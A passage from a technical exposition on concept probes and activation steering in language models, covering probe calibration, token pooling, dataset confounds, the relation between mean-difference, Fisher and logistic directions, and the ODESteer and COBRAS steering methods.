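A trained probe may rank activations well but give scores on the wrong scale. Suppose an overconfident probe gives the logit 5x in the example, where the true score is 2x. It ranks activations just as well as the true score, but at x = 1 it gives 5 units of evidence instead of 2. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015) describe a correction in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*. They prove that if a score is a strictly increasing or decreasing function of the density ratio, the ratio of the score's densities under the two classes equals the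 density ratio for the full vector x. The probe can therefore be corrected by collecting its outputs on held-out positive and negative samples, estimating the one-dimensional density of each set, for instance with histograms, and taking the log ratio of the two densities. In the example, the outputs have means 5 and -5 and standard deviation 5, so the log ratio at an output of 5 is 2, which matches the true score at x = 1.

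Calibration cannot fix a probe that ranks activations wrongly. The calibrated score still correctly measures the evidence in the probe's output, but the activation contains more evidence than that output does.

### Scores over many tokens

A text has an activation at every token, and it is tempting to add up their scores. If the activations x1, ..., xT are independent of each other once the class is known, this is exactly right. The joint density for each class is then a product of the individual densities, and its logarithm is a sum:

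log p+(x1, ..., xT)/p-(x1, ..., xT) = score(x1) + ... + score(xT).

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald and Alan Turing independently developed a decision procedure that adds the log ratio of each new observation to a running total and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower threshold. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020) describe this history in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*.

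Tokens of one text do not meet the condition. They share a topic, an author and a style, and, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, each activation already contains information from preceding tokens. In the extreme case, ten activations are identical and each scores 0.5. Their scores sum to 5, which implies odds of 148 to 1 at equal base rates. But the repeated activations add no evidence, so the correct total is 0.5, or odds of 1.6 to 1.

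Partial dependence between tokens can also make the sum of their scores far too large. Let each token follow the normal example, and let any two tokens in a text have correlation ρ within each class. The correct score for the whole text is then the sum of the token scores divided by 1 + (T - 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the sum is 5.5 times the correct score for ten tokens and 50.5 times for a hundred. The correct score is 1.82 times the average token score for ten tokens and 1.98 times for a hundred. In this model, the average is therefore much better than the sum for comparing short and long texts.

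Ebihara and colleagues correct the sum directly. If each observation depends only on the one before it, the log ratio for the sequence is the sum of the logits for all adjacent pairs, minus the logits for the single observations that two pairs share, minus the log prior odds. They classify videos with this formula and with versions that have longer memory. An activation in a language model can depend on every earlier token, so a formula with short memory would be approximate.

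People who train probes on language models usually avoid the problem by reducing each text to one vector or one score, which they call pooling. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares four common rules:

- the activation at the last token
- the mean over all tokens
- the highest average score in any window of 16 tokens
- a weighted average whose weights the probe learns, called attention pooling

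If pooling produces one vector per text, p+ and p- are densities over pooled vectors, and the derivation from Bayes' rule applies without any assumption about how the tokens depend on each other. For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation.

The best rule depends on where in the text the evidence is. McKenzie and colleagues got the best results with rules that weigh every token. The last token consistently did poorly, probably because judging the stakes of a conversation often requires reading all of it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the last token worked best for sycophancy. The replies in that dataset followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference. Sadeghi and Becker also found that the last token worked better than the maximum over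 tokens for truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores texts for environmental, social and governance content, reports that the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum for the other two.

### Differences between the datasets

Confounds such as the text probability of the city statements also contribute to the score, and their contribution can be large. Suppose a researcher collects polite replies with a mean length of 120 tokens and impolite replies with a mean of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. Suppose also that the activations encode length, and that length is independent of everything else in the activation within each group. The log density ratio is then a sum of two parts, one of which is 0.05 × (length - 110). A reply of 170 tokens gets 3 units from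 its length alone, which multiplies the odds of "polite" by about 20.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma does not prevent this problem. On these data, a score that ignored length would detect fewer of the polite replies, so the optimal score has to use length. Testing on held-out replies from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because they have the same difference in length.

Researchers therefore try to remove such differences from the data. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on particular words. They switched to generating situations first and then messages based on them. They then trained a classifier only on which words occurred in each message, and removed the examples whose labels it could predict from words such as "minor" or "trivial". In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours*,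 the positive and negative samples for deception contain the same truncated fact, and only the instruction to be honest or deceptive differs. The probe reads only the tokens of the fact, because the instruction would reveal the label.

Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about the concept. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) did this with a small model trained on short stories. Probes on the randomised network performed far worse than probes on the trained one but still better than chance, so some of the separation came from the texts themselves.

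The most direct test uses texts from a different source. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* trained its high-stakes probes on synthetic messages, and their AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations. A confound in the training data would produce such a drop, but so would real conversations that express high stakes in ways that the synthetic messages don't.

### The choice of negatives

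Even with no confounds, the score depends on which negatives the researcher chose. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the densities of activations from French, English and German texts. Then

log(p1/p3) = log(p1/p2) + log(p2/p3).

The score for "French against German" is the score for "French against English" plus the score for "English against German", so the two French scores are equal only at activations that are equally probable in English and German.

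Suppose the three populations are round Gaussians with variance 1 in a plane, with English centred at (0, 0), French at (3, 0) and German at (0, 3). The table gives the scores at the three centres.

| Activation at the centre of | French against English | English against German | French against German |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| English | -4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| German | -4.5 | -4.5 | -9 |

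A typical English text gets -4.5 on the French-against-English score and 0 on the French-against-German score. With a threshold of zero, the first score wrongly flags 7% of English texts as French, and the second flags half of them. The two scores also rise fastest in directions 45 degrees apart, (1, 0) for the first and (1, -1) for the second.

Mixing English and German negatives in equal numbers gives scores of 5.2, -3.8 and -8.3 at the French, English and German centres, so English and German both now get clearly negative scores. But this score is no longer linear. Any score for French is also relative to the negatives chosen, so Italian could still score high if its activations resemble French ones.

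This matters most when the negatives leave out a closely related concept. For example, a sycophantic reply agrees with a user who is wrong, so if the negatives were all disagreements, a score for agreement would separate the samples perfectly. To prevent this, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* uses replies that agree with a user who is right as 29% of its negatives. The paper did not measure how well its probes separate sycophantic from honest agreement, and it acknowledges that its results may partly reflect agreement alone.

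### Activations far from both populations

The density ratio doesn't show how large either density is. In the example with means 1 and -1, the score at x = 10 is 20, so at equal base rates the odds are almost 500 million to 1 in favour of the concept. But p+ is about 10^-18 there, and p- is about 2 × 10^-27, so an activation at x = 10 almost certainly came from neither population. The Neyman-Pearson lemma doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the data came from one of the two densities.

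The score at such points also depends heavily on details that matter little near the data. If the negative population had a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1, the true score would change from 2 to 1.4 at x = 1 and from 20 to -4.4 at x = 10.

An activation can be far from both populations and still have an ordinary score, because it has thousands of dimensions and moving it perpendicular to w leaves a linear score unchanged. A probe trained on statements about cities will also assign a number to computer code or a poem, and that number doesn't show that the input is unlike the training data. Steering can create the same problem, since adding a large multiple of a direction can push the activation out of the region where either population occurs. Dalili and colleagues note that an activation can align with a contrastive direction without being close to the contrastive data, so they compute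 a separate measure of support before they steer.

A concept score is a single number that compares two densities. It is easy to confuse with the "score function" of statistics and generative modelling, which is the gradient of a log density. Statisticians traditionally take this gradient with respect to a model's parameters, while researchers in generative modelling take it with respect to x. The latter gradient, ∇ log p(x), is a vector that points towards more probable values of x.

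The gradient of the concept score is the difference between the two populations' score functions. In the example, these are 1 - x for the positive population and -1 - x for the negative one. At x = 10 they equal -9 and -11, so both point back towards the data. Their difference is 2, so following the gradient of the concept score would move the activation further from the data.

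## How the logistic, mean-difference and Fisher directions are related

The gradient of the log density ratio at an activation x points in the direction in which a small step raises the concept score fastest. If the log ratio is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the concept has a single direction. The mean-difference, Fisher and logistic directions each equal this gradient under assumptions of different strength about how activations vary around their class means.

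### The gradient for Gaussian populations

A Gaussian population with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ has the log density

log p(x) = constant - (1/2)(x - μ)·Σ^-1(x - μ),

and its gradient is -Σ^-1(x - μ), which points from x back towards the mean, adjusted for the covariance.

Suppose first that both populations have the identity matrix as their covariance, so that every entry has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated. The gradient of the log density ratio is then

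-(x - μ+) + (x - μ-) = μ+ - μ- = δ.

The activation x cancels, leaving the mean difference δ. Zhao and colleagues use this derivation to interpret contrastive activation addition, which steers with δ. If the variance in every direction is σ² instead of 1, the gradient is δ/σ², which still points along δ.

Now let the two populations share an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ. The same subtraction gives

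-Σ^-1(x - μ+) + Σ^-1(x - μ-) = Σ^-1 δ,

which is the Fisher direction. If the covariances differ between the classes, x no longer cancels and the gradient changes from one activation to the next.

The mean-difference direction δ and the Fisher direction Σ^-1 δ are parallel whenever δ is an eigenvector of Σ, even if Σ is not the identity. This condition means that variation along δ is uncorrelated with variation in every perpendicular direction. Otherwise, the angle between the two directions can be large, though it stays below 90 degrees. If the variance in the most variable direction is κ times that in the least variable one, the cosine of the angle can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), so the angle can reach about 53 degrees for κ = 9 and 86 degrees for κ = 1,000.

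### An example with two entries

Consider activations with only two entries, x1 and x2. The positive mean is (1, 0), the negative mean is (-1, 0), and both populations are Gaussian with covariance

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

Such data could arise if x2 encodes a statement's length minus the average length, and true and false statements have the same average length. The entry x1 is then the sum of a truth term (1 for true statements, -1 for false ones), 0.8 times x2, and independent noise with variance 0.36.

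The mean difference is δ = (2, 0). The inverse of Σ is [[2.78, -2.22], [-2.22, 2.78]], so the Fisher direction is Σ^-1 δ = (5.56, -4.44), which is 39 degrees from δ.

Scoring activations by δ amounts to reading x1 alone. Its class means are 1 and -1 and its standard deviation is 1, so a threshold at zero classifies 84% of each class correctly. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two classes' accuracies, is therefore 84%. The Fisher score is

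5.56 x1 - 4.44 x2 = 5.56 (x1 - 0.8 x2).

Subtracting 0.8 x2 from x1 removes the contribution of length. The result is 1 or -1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, and balanced accuracy rises to 95%.

The weight on x2 is negative because x2 shows how much of x1 comes from length, not because short statements tend to be true. A classifier using only x2 would do no better than guessing. For example, the activation (0.5, 1.5) has a positive x1, so δ classifies it as true. But a length of 1.5 contributes 1.2 to x1, and subtracting this leaves -0.7. The log density ratio is -3.9, or odds of about 49 to 1 that the statement is false.

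Making a statement longer by one unit moves its activation by (0.8, 1). This changes the δ score by 1.6 and the Fisher score by 0, because the Fisher direction is perpendicular to (0.8, 1). Marks and Tegmark describe a similar case, in which a model encodes truth along one direction and an independent feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. They regard the resulting tilt of the logistic direction as a weakness, since the mean difference recovers the truth direction and the logistic direction does not. This also holds in the example, where the truth direction is (1, 0). But the tilt also raises the accuracy from 84% to 95%, so whether it is a weakness depends on what the direction is used for.

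The benefit of the tilt also depends on the correlation staying the same. If x1 and x2 were uncorrelated in a new collection of statements, the old Fisher direction would classify 78% of them correctly, or 72% if the correlation were -0.8. The mean difference would still classify 84% correctly in both cases. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction Σ^-1 when they test a probe on held-out statements from its training dataset and omit it when they test on other datasets.

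Each of the two directions also solves a maximisation problem that doesn't assume Gaussian classes. Among unit vectors, the one along δ gives the largest difference between the classes' mean scores, as Sadeghi and Becker note. The Fisher direction gives the largest difference relative to the spread of the scores within each class. In the example, the unit vector along δ separates the mean scores by 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The unit vector along Σ^-1 δ separates them by 1.56, but the standard deviation is 0.47, so the means are 3.33 standard deviations apart. We write Δ for this number, which is the Mahalanobis distance between the populations, the square root of δ·Σ^-1 δ.

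### Why different classifiers find the same direction

In logistic regression the estimated log ratio is w·x plus a constant, so its gradient is w. If the populations are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the true log ratio is also linear. The true ratio then minimizes the expected log loss, so the minimizing w equals Σ^-1 δ in both length and direction. With unlimited samples from the example, logistic regression would return w = (5.56, -4.44).

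Other linear classifiers find the same direction here, as whitening shows. Whitening replaces x with z = Σ^(-1/2) x, which turns the within-class covariance into the identity matrix. Both populations become round clouds, symmetric about the line through their means. Any component of a classifier's weight vector perpendicular to that line adds noise to every score but no information about the label. For a convex loss, such noise can only increase the expected loss, so the best weight vector lies along the line. In the original coordinates, this weight vector points in the Fisher direction.

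Marks and Tegmark prove the logistic case through the same change of coordinates. The result requires the length of w to be unconstrained. A strong penalty on the length moves the fitted direction towards δ. In *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, Lee and Wang derive the corresponding solution for the support vector machine, which is also a multiple of Σ^-1 δ. In the example, the factor is 0.61.

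For least-squares regression on the labels, the agreement doesn't even need Gaussian data. Let y be 1 for positive samples and 0 for negative ones, and let π be the share of positives. The least-squares weights satisfy

Σx w = Cov(x, y),

where Σx is the covariance of all the activations pooled together. The right-hand side is π(1 - π)δ. The pooled covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the distance between the means:

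Σx = Σ + π(1 - π) δδ^T,

where δδ^T is the matrix of products of the entries of δ. Trying w = cΣ^-1 δ in the equation gives

c (1 + π(1 - π)Δ²) δ = π(1 - π) δ,

which has the solution c = π(1 - π)/(1 + π(1 - π)Δ²). Least squares therefore always returns the Fisher direction, multiplied by c. With equal classes in the example, c is 0.066 and the weights are (0.37, -0.29), about a fifteenth as long as the gradient of the log ratio. The identity also holds for finite samples, with sample means and covariances, as long as the covariance matrix has an inverse.

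One can convert these weights to log-odds units by dividing them by π(1 - π)(1 - R²), where R² is the share of the labels' variance that the regression explains. Here R² is 0.74, and dividing recovers (5.56, -4.44). The conversion requires the Gaussian model, because Σ^-1 δ is the gradient of the log ratio only under that model. The RAND paper *Logistic regression and discriminant analysis by ordinary least squares* starts from the same connection. It notes that, under normality assumptions, the maximum-likelihood estimates of the logistic coefficients are those of the discriminant function.

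### What logistic regression avoids assuming

Interpreting Σ^-1 δ as the gradient of the log ratio requires assuming the shape of both populations' distributions. Logistic regression assumes only that the two densities are related by an exponential tilt and, as Lee and Wang put it, leaves the distribution of x unspecified.

In a second small example, the logistic and Fisher directions are 38 degrees apart. The first entry, u, is normal with variance 1 and has mean 1 for positive samples and -1 for negative ones. The second entry, v, equals 1 when u is above 2 and 0 otherwise, like a network unit that switches on only for extreme inputs. Because u determines v, v adds no information about the label, and the log density ratio is exactly 2u. Logistic regression recovers the weights (2, 0), while the Fisher direction is (2.21, -1.71).

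The negative weight on v comes from fitting a straight line to labels that never exceed 1. At large u the line overshoots the labels, and the negative weight on v lowers it. As a result, the Fisher score ranks some activations wrongly. For example, an activation with u = 2.1 scores 2.94 and one with u = 1.9 scores 4.20, although the first is stronger evidence for the concept.

Real activations are probably not Gaussian, so this robustness is an advantage. It is limited, though, because neither method recovers a nonlinear log ratio.

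### What it costs when the Gaussian model is true

When the populations are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the Fisher direction makes better use of a limited sample than logistic regression does. Efron (1975) compared the two methods by their excess error, the amount by which a fitted classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. For large samples, both excess errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, so their ratio approaches a constant. Efron found that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as efficient as the Fisher method. At an efficiency of one half, it needs twice as many samples to reach the same expected error.

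This is because the methods weight the samples differently. Every sample counts equally in estimating the means and the covariance. In logistic regression, a sample with predicted probability p contributes information about the weights in proportion to p(1 - p), which is 0.25 on the boundary and close to zero far from it. At the positive mean in the example, p is 0.996 and p(1 - p) is 0.004. The average of p(1 - p) over all samples is 0.036.

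For the example with equal classes, Lee and Wang's version of Efron's formula gives an efficiency of 0.54. With 200 samples, the Fisher classifier's expected error is about 0.11 percentage points above the minimum of 4.8%, and logistic regression's is about 0.21 points above it. A large relative loss can therefore be small in absolute terms, as McLachlan and Byth (1979) pointed out in reply to Efron. They compared the expected error rates and found that logistic regression's was not much higher, even for widely separated populations.

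Lee and Wang extended the comparison to other losses, for populations where the lowest possible error is between 4% and 10%. The support vector machine was two fifths to two thirds as efficient as the Gaussian method. Boosting, which uses the exponential loss, was one fifth to one half as efficient as the Gaussian method. A support vector machine with the squared hinge loss was more efficient than logistic regression.

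According to *Asymptotic efficiency of logistic-regression relative to linear discriminant-analysis* (Ruizvelasco, 1991), the relative efficiency of the two methods does not depend on the number of explanatory variables. But each method's excess error grows with that number, and the formula for relative efficiency holds only when samples far outnumber variables. A few thousand statements are too few for activations with 4,096 entries, and Σ then has no inverse.

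### Steepest ascent depends on how distance is measured

The gradient is the direction of steepest ascent only if we measure a step by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This choice is easy to overlook because the usual definition of the gradient includes it.

Suppose instead that a step v has squared length v·Mv for some matrix M, which plays the role of a metric. To find the steepest direction, maximise the increase w·v over all steps of length 1. At the maximum, w is proportional to Mv, so the best step is proportional to M^-1 w. With M equal to the identity, this is w. With M = Σ^-1, which measures each step against the variation within the classes, it is Σw. For the Fisher score, w = Σ^-1 δ, and therefore

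Σw = ΣΣ^-1 δ = δ.

The mean difference is thus also a direction of steepest ascent for the optimal score, if we measure distance in within-class standard deviations. The table shows how much the example's log density ratio increases for a step of length 1 under each metric.

| Direction of the step | Euclidean length 1 | Length 1 under Σ^-1 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = (2, 0) | 5.56 | 3.33 |
| Σ^-1 δ = (5.56, -4.44) | 7.11 | 3.20 |

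The ranking reverses because x1 and x2 usually rise and fall together within a class. A step along the Fisher direction raises one and lowers the other, so a step of the same Euclidean length is longer in this direction when measured with Σ^-1.

Someone who wants to move an activation can therefore justify either direction as the steepest. Starting from the negative mean (-1, 0), adding δ reaches the positive mean (1, 0) and raises the log ratio from -5.56 to 5.56. A step of length 1.56 along the Fisher direction gives the same increase and ends at (0.22, -0.98). Because the two end points have the same score, the score alone gives no reason to prefer one. The Fisher step is shorter, but part of its increase comes from changing the length entry, which has nothing to do with truth.

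The data also don't determine which metric is right for steering. That depends on how the later layers respond to a step, which neither Euclidean length nor Σ^-1 measures. Kiho Park and colleagues also need a suitable inner product to unify reading and steering. Dalili and colleagues treat activations as points on a sphere, because activations at a given layer have nearly equal lengths, and keep only the part of the gradient that is tangent to the sphere. For a linear score and an activation x of length 1, that part is w - (w·x)x, so the direction varies with x even though w is constant.

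### Filters and patterns

Researchers who analyse brain recordings met the same distinction earlier. They train linear classifiers on measurements from many electrodes or brain locations, called channels. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why a channel with a large weight may not take part in the mental process under study. Its extreme example is a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut, and so might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

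Their simplest example has two channels. One records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are 1 and -1, even though the second channel contains no signal. In another example, with Gaussian classes, the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), although the class means differ only in the first channel. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

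Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter and contrast it with a pattern. A filter w extracts an estimate of the signal from the data, as w·x. A pattern a describes how the signal appears in the data, through a model of the form

x = a s + noise,

where s is the signal. An entry of the pattern is large if the corresponding entry of x varies with the signal. An entry of the filter can be large for that reason or because it helps to cancel noise, and its size and sign do not show which.

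They also prove how to obtain the pattern that belongs to a filter. For a single signal, and with the data centred on their mean, it is

a = Σx w / (variance of w·x).

This is the result of regressing each entry of x on the extracted signal. In the example, Σx is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] when the classes are equally large, and multiplying it by the Fisher direction gives (7.56, 0). Dividing by the score's variance, 42, gives the pattern (0.18, 0). An increase of 1 in the log density ratio goes with an average increase of 0.18 in x1 and none in x2. The score changes by 11.1 between the class means, and 11.1 times 0.18 is 2, which is the full mean difference.

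This agreement holds in general because Σx Σ^-1 δ is always a multiple of δ, as Sadeghi and Becker show. The mean difference is therefore the pattern for the Fisher direction, which is the filter, and can be computed without fitting a probe. The same is true for a logistic direction when the shared-covariance model holds. Otherwise, its pattern can differ somewhat from δ. In the example with the entry v, the mean difference is (2, 0.16), while the pattern of the logistic direction is proportional to (2, 0.20).

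The filter and the pattern are parallel if all entries of x are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Haufe and colleagues consider uncorrelated channels very rare in brain recordings. There is also little reason to expect uncorrelated entries in a residual stream, because every layer adds its output to the stream.

A pattern describes association, so it includes any confounds in the samples. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that a pattern computed with their formula is only as good as the extracted signal it comes from.

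### Rescaled and whitened activations

A change of units affects the filter and the pattern in opposite ways. Let z = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. The class means move with the activations, so the mean difference in the new coordinates is Aδ. The weight vector of a score has to change so that every activation keeps its score, which requires multiplying it by the inverse of the transpose of A. The Fisher formula does this automatically:

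(AΣA^T)^-1 Aδ = (A^T)^-1 Σ^-1 δ.

Fisher scores and the scores of logistic regression without a penalty are therefore the same in any linear coordinates. Changing coordinates with an invertible matrix A turns the mean-difference score δ·x into (Aδ)·(Ax), which can rank activations differently.

The angle between the two directions also depends on the units. If a change of units multiplies x2 by ten, δ is still (2, 0), but the Fisher direction becomes (5.56, -0.44), only 5 degrees away. Multiplying x1 by ten instead gives (20, 0) and (0.56, -4.44), which are 83 degrees apart. In both cases, the mean-difference direction still classifies with 84% accuracy and the Fisher direction with 95%. The cosine similarity between a mean-difference and a logistic direction, such as the 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, therefore measures how much they differ in the model's own coordinates, not how differently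 they detect the concept.

After whitening, the mean difference δ and the Fisher direction are the same vector. In the example, this vector is (2.98, -1.49), and its length, 3.33, is the Mahalanobis distance. Marks and Tegmark describe their corrected probe as a projection onto the mean difference after whitening. Converting the whitened vector back to the original coordinates gives different results depending on its use. If it is a set of weights for scoring, multiplying it by Σ^(-1/2) gives the Fisher direction, Σ^-1 δ. If it is a step to add to activations, multiplying it by Σ^(1/2) gives δ.

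The same ambiguity arises in practice because many people standardise each entry to unit variance before they fit a probe. In the example, the standard deviations of the pooled entries are 1.41 and 1, and the probe's weights on the standardised entries are (7.86, -4.44). Dividing each weight by its standard deviation gives the original filter, (5.56, -4.44). But a step along the standardised weights has to be multiplied by the standard deviations, which gives (11.11, -4.44) in the original activations. These two vectors are 39 and 22 degrees from δ, respectively. If a paper reports steering "along the probe direction" after standardising, the phrase could refer to either one.

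Sadeghi and Becker needed both rules to transfer directions between language models whose activations have different widths. They fitted one linear map from the activations of model A to those of model B on neutral text, and a separate map from B to A. They transferred steering vectors from A to B by applying the first map, and probes by applying the transpose of the second. Applying the transpose to a probe is equivalent to mapping B's activations into A's space and scoring them with the original probe. They found that probes and steering vectors each transferred well only under their own rule. The two rules give the same result if the map only rotates activations, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles.

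## Directions that depend on the current activation

A single direction describes the log density ratio fully only if the gradient is the same at every activation. For Gaussian populations with different covariance matrices, Σ+ for the positive one and Σ- for the negative one, the gradient is

Σ-^-1(x - μ-) - Σ+^-1(x - μ+).

This changes with x, so two steering methods from 2026, ODESteer and COBRAS, recompute the direction as they move an activation.

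### Where a fixed direction fails

In the earlier example, both populations are normal with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 2 for the positive population and 1 for the negative population. The gradient of the score is 0.75x, so a small increase in x raises the score at x = 1 and lowers it at x = -1. A small decrease does the opposite.

Moving too far along a fixed direction can also lower the density ratio. Suppose the positive activations are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the negative ones with mean -1 and standard deviation 2. The gradient of the log density ratio is then 1.25 - 0.75x, which is zero at x = 1.67 and negative beyond it. An activation at -1 has a log density ratio of -1.3. Adding 2 to the activation raises the log ratio to 1.2, but adding 6 lowers it to -2.8, because at x = 5 the wider negative population is the more likely source.

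In higher dimensions, the gradient can change direction without reversing. An example is the earlier score for French against an equal mixture of English and German, with the French, English and German centres at (3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 3). The gradients at the English and German centres are (3, -0.03) and (3, -2.97), which are 44 degrees apart. The gradient at the English centre points almost entirely towards French, while the one at the German centre also points away from German.

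### How ODESteer computes its direction

ODESteer, a method by Zhao and colleagues, replaces the linear logit with a quadratic one. It scales each activation to length 1, then uses polynomial count sketch to compress the millions of squares and pairwise products of its coordinates into 8,000 random features.

The sketch assigns every entry of the activation to one of 8,000 bins at random, gives it a random sign and adds up each bin. It does this twice with independent assignments. It then multiplies every bin of the first set by every bin of the second and adds each product to the output bin whose number is the sum of the two bin numbers, counting around from 8,000 to the start. Each output is a signed sum of products of two entries. For an activation with 4,096 entries and one added constant, about 2,100 products go into each output. The random signs make unrelated products cancel on average,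 so the dot product of two feature vectors approximates a chosen function of the original activations. With Zhao and colleagues' settings, this function is

(0.1 x·y + 1)² = 1 + 0.2 x·y + 0.01 (x·y)².

Logistic regression on these features gives a weight vector w and a bias b, and the estimated log density ratio is

h(x) = w·φ(x) + b + log(N-/N+),

where φ(x) stands for the 8,000 features. By the chain rule, its gradient is J^T w, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the entries of x. ODESteer rescales this gradient to length 1, moves the activation a short distance along it, and computes the gradient again at the new point. It takes ten such steps, each a tenth of a total distance T, for every token that the model generates. Zhao and colleagues set T to 20–23 for Falcon-7B, 3–4 for Mistral-7B and 4–6 for Llama 3.1-8B.

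Following the gradient in small steps amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation (the "ODE" in the name) by Euler's method. In the example where adding 6 overshoots, taking ten steps of 0.6 from x = -1 moves the activation up to 2.0, where the gradient is negative, and then back and forth between 1.4 and 2.0. It ends at 1.4, where the log ratio is 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.36.

### What accounts for the gain

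Zhao and colleagues tested which part of the method matters by comparing it with two simpler ones. Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers along a constant logistic direction. One-step ODESteer uses the quadratic score but moves the whole distance T along the first gradient. The table shows their TruthfulQA scores, calculated as the percentage of answers rated truthful multiplied by the percentage rated informative. The second factor penalises a model that avoids falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

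| Model | ITI | One-step ODESteer | Full ODESteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 34.7 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.4 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 54.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 |

One step achieves between 81% and 88% of the gain over ITI. Solving the equation more accurately with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta solver adds almost nothing (the scores were 42.8, 60.2 and 63.3). The extra steps seem to matter more for helpfulness, which Zhao and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected replies. On Mistral-7B, the share of replies that a reward model preferred to the unsteered ones rose from 51.8% with ITI to 54.1% with one step and 56.1% with ten. The paper prints the standard deviations over three runs as fractions beside percentages. They are probably two to three points, so differences of two points are hard to distinguish from noise here.

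The large first difference, between ITI and one-step ODESteer, is harder to interpret because the methods differ in more than their use of polynomial features. Both do act at the same layer, and both move an activation by the same kind of distance, since Zhao and colleagues scale ITI's direction to length 1 and report its best result over the same range of T.

Unlike ITI, ODESteer also scales activations to length 1 before the fit, a step Dalili and colleagues describe as part of its feature map. The score then depends only on the direction of the activation x, so its gradient is always perpendicular to x. ITI's constant vector can also have a component along x, which changes the length of x.

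The scaling also affects any penalty on the weights. For an activation of length 10, the linear part of ODESteer's features is equivalent to the original entries multiplied by about 0.045. A classifier needs larger weights on these smaller inputs, so the same penalty on squared weights is about 500 times as strong as on the original entries. A strong penalty moves a logistic direction towards the mean difference. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether they normalised ITI's inputs or how they penalised either regression.

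The settings also make the quadratic part of the features small. For activations of length 1, x·y is at most 1, so the quadratic term contributes at most 0.01 to the dot product of two feature vectors, while the linear term contributes up to 0.2. The classifier can still learn a strongly quadratic score, but a penalty discourages this. The ablation doesn't include a linear probe on the same normalised activations with the same penalty, which would show how much the quadratic terms contribute.

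### Why a rising score need not become positive

Zhao and colleagues also treat the log density ratio as a barrier function, a term from control theory for a function that is positive in a desirable region and negative outside it. Their proposition guarantees that if following the steering field increases this function at every point in the space, an activation that follows the field will eventually enter the region where the log density ratio is positive and stay there.

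A score that never falls cannot drop back below zero once it reaches zero, but it may never get there. For example, a score of -1 - e^-t at time t always rises, but it starts at -2 and never passes -1. Requiring the score to rise at no less than some constant positive rate is sufficient to ensure that it reaches zero. If the score always rises by at least 0.1 per unit of time, an activation that starts with a score of -2 reaches zero within 20 units.

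The proof for ODESteer also shows only that the score rises "almost everywhere", which allows isolated points where the gradient is zero. One such point can stop an activation. Suppose 95% of the positive activations lie around 5 and the other 5% around -5, both with standard deviation 1, while the negative activations lie around -5 with standard deviation 2. At x = -5, the positive density is a tenth of the negative density, so the log ratio is -2.3. The log ratio still has a local peak there, because the small positive cluster is narrower than the negative population around it. An activation that starts at -6 or -2 moves to -5 and stays there, even though the log ratio near x = 5 is about 13.

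Concept data could easily have this shape, for instance if a few truthful answers resemble typical false ones. If ODESteer's score depends only on the direction of an activation, its gradient must vanish somewhere, because a continuous function on a sphere always has a highest point, from which no direction leads uphill.

Zhao and colleagues also checked this behaviour on 100 randomly chosen negative activations from TruthfulQA, and the estimated score rose consistently along their paths. This supports the method in practice on the data for which they built the score. However, the score is the classifier's estimate, and the true density ratio could behave differently where a path leaves the training data.

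### COBRAS and kernel estimates on a sphere

COBRAS, the method of Dalili and colleagues, steers by comparing the current activation with stored samples, without fitting a classifier. It scales every activation to length 1 and measures distances as angles along the surface of the sphere.

The theory starts from the Schrödinger bridge, the random process that carries the negative population to the positive one while departing least from Brownian motion. With finite samples, this becomes a table with a row for each negative sample and a column for each positive one. Each entry starts at e^(-d²/2ε), where d is the distance between the two samples and ε controls how quickly entries shrink with distance. The Sinkhorn algorithm then rescales rows and columns in turn until all rows have the same total and all columns have the same total. The multipliers it finds, one per sample, are called potentials.

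To steer an activation x, COBRAS averages the directions along the sphere from x to the positive samples and subtracts the average of the directions to the negative samples. Each sample's weight in its average depends on the fitted table and on a kernel e^(-d²/2b), where d is now the sample's distance from x and b is the bandwidth. COBRAS takes ten steps along the sphere, recomputing the averages each time, and then restores the activation's original length.

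Dalili and colleagues prove that this field becomes a log-density-ratio gradient in one limit. As ε grows without bound, all the starting entries become equal and the table stops favouring particular pairs. Only the kernel weights remain, and the field becomes b times the gradient of

log(average kernel over positive samples / average kernel over negative samples).

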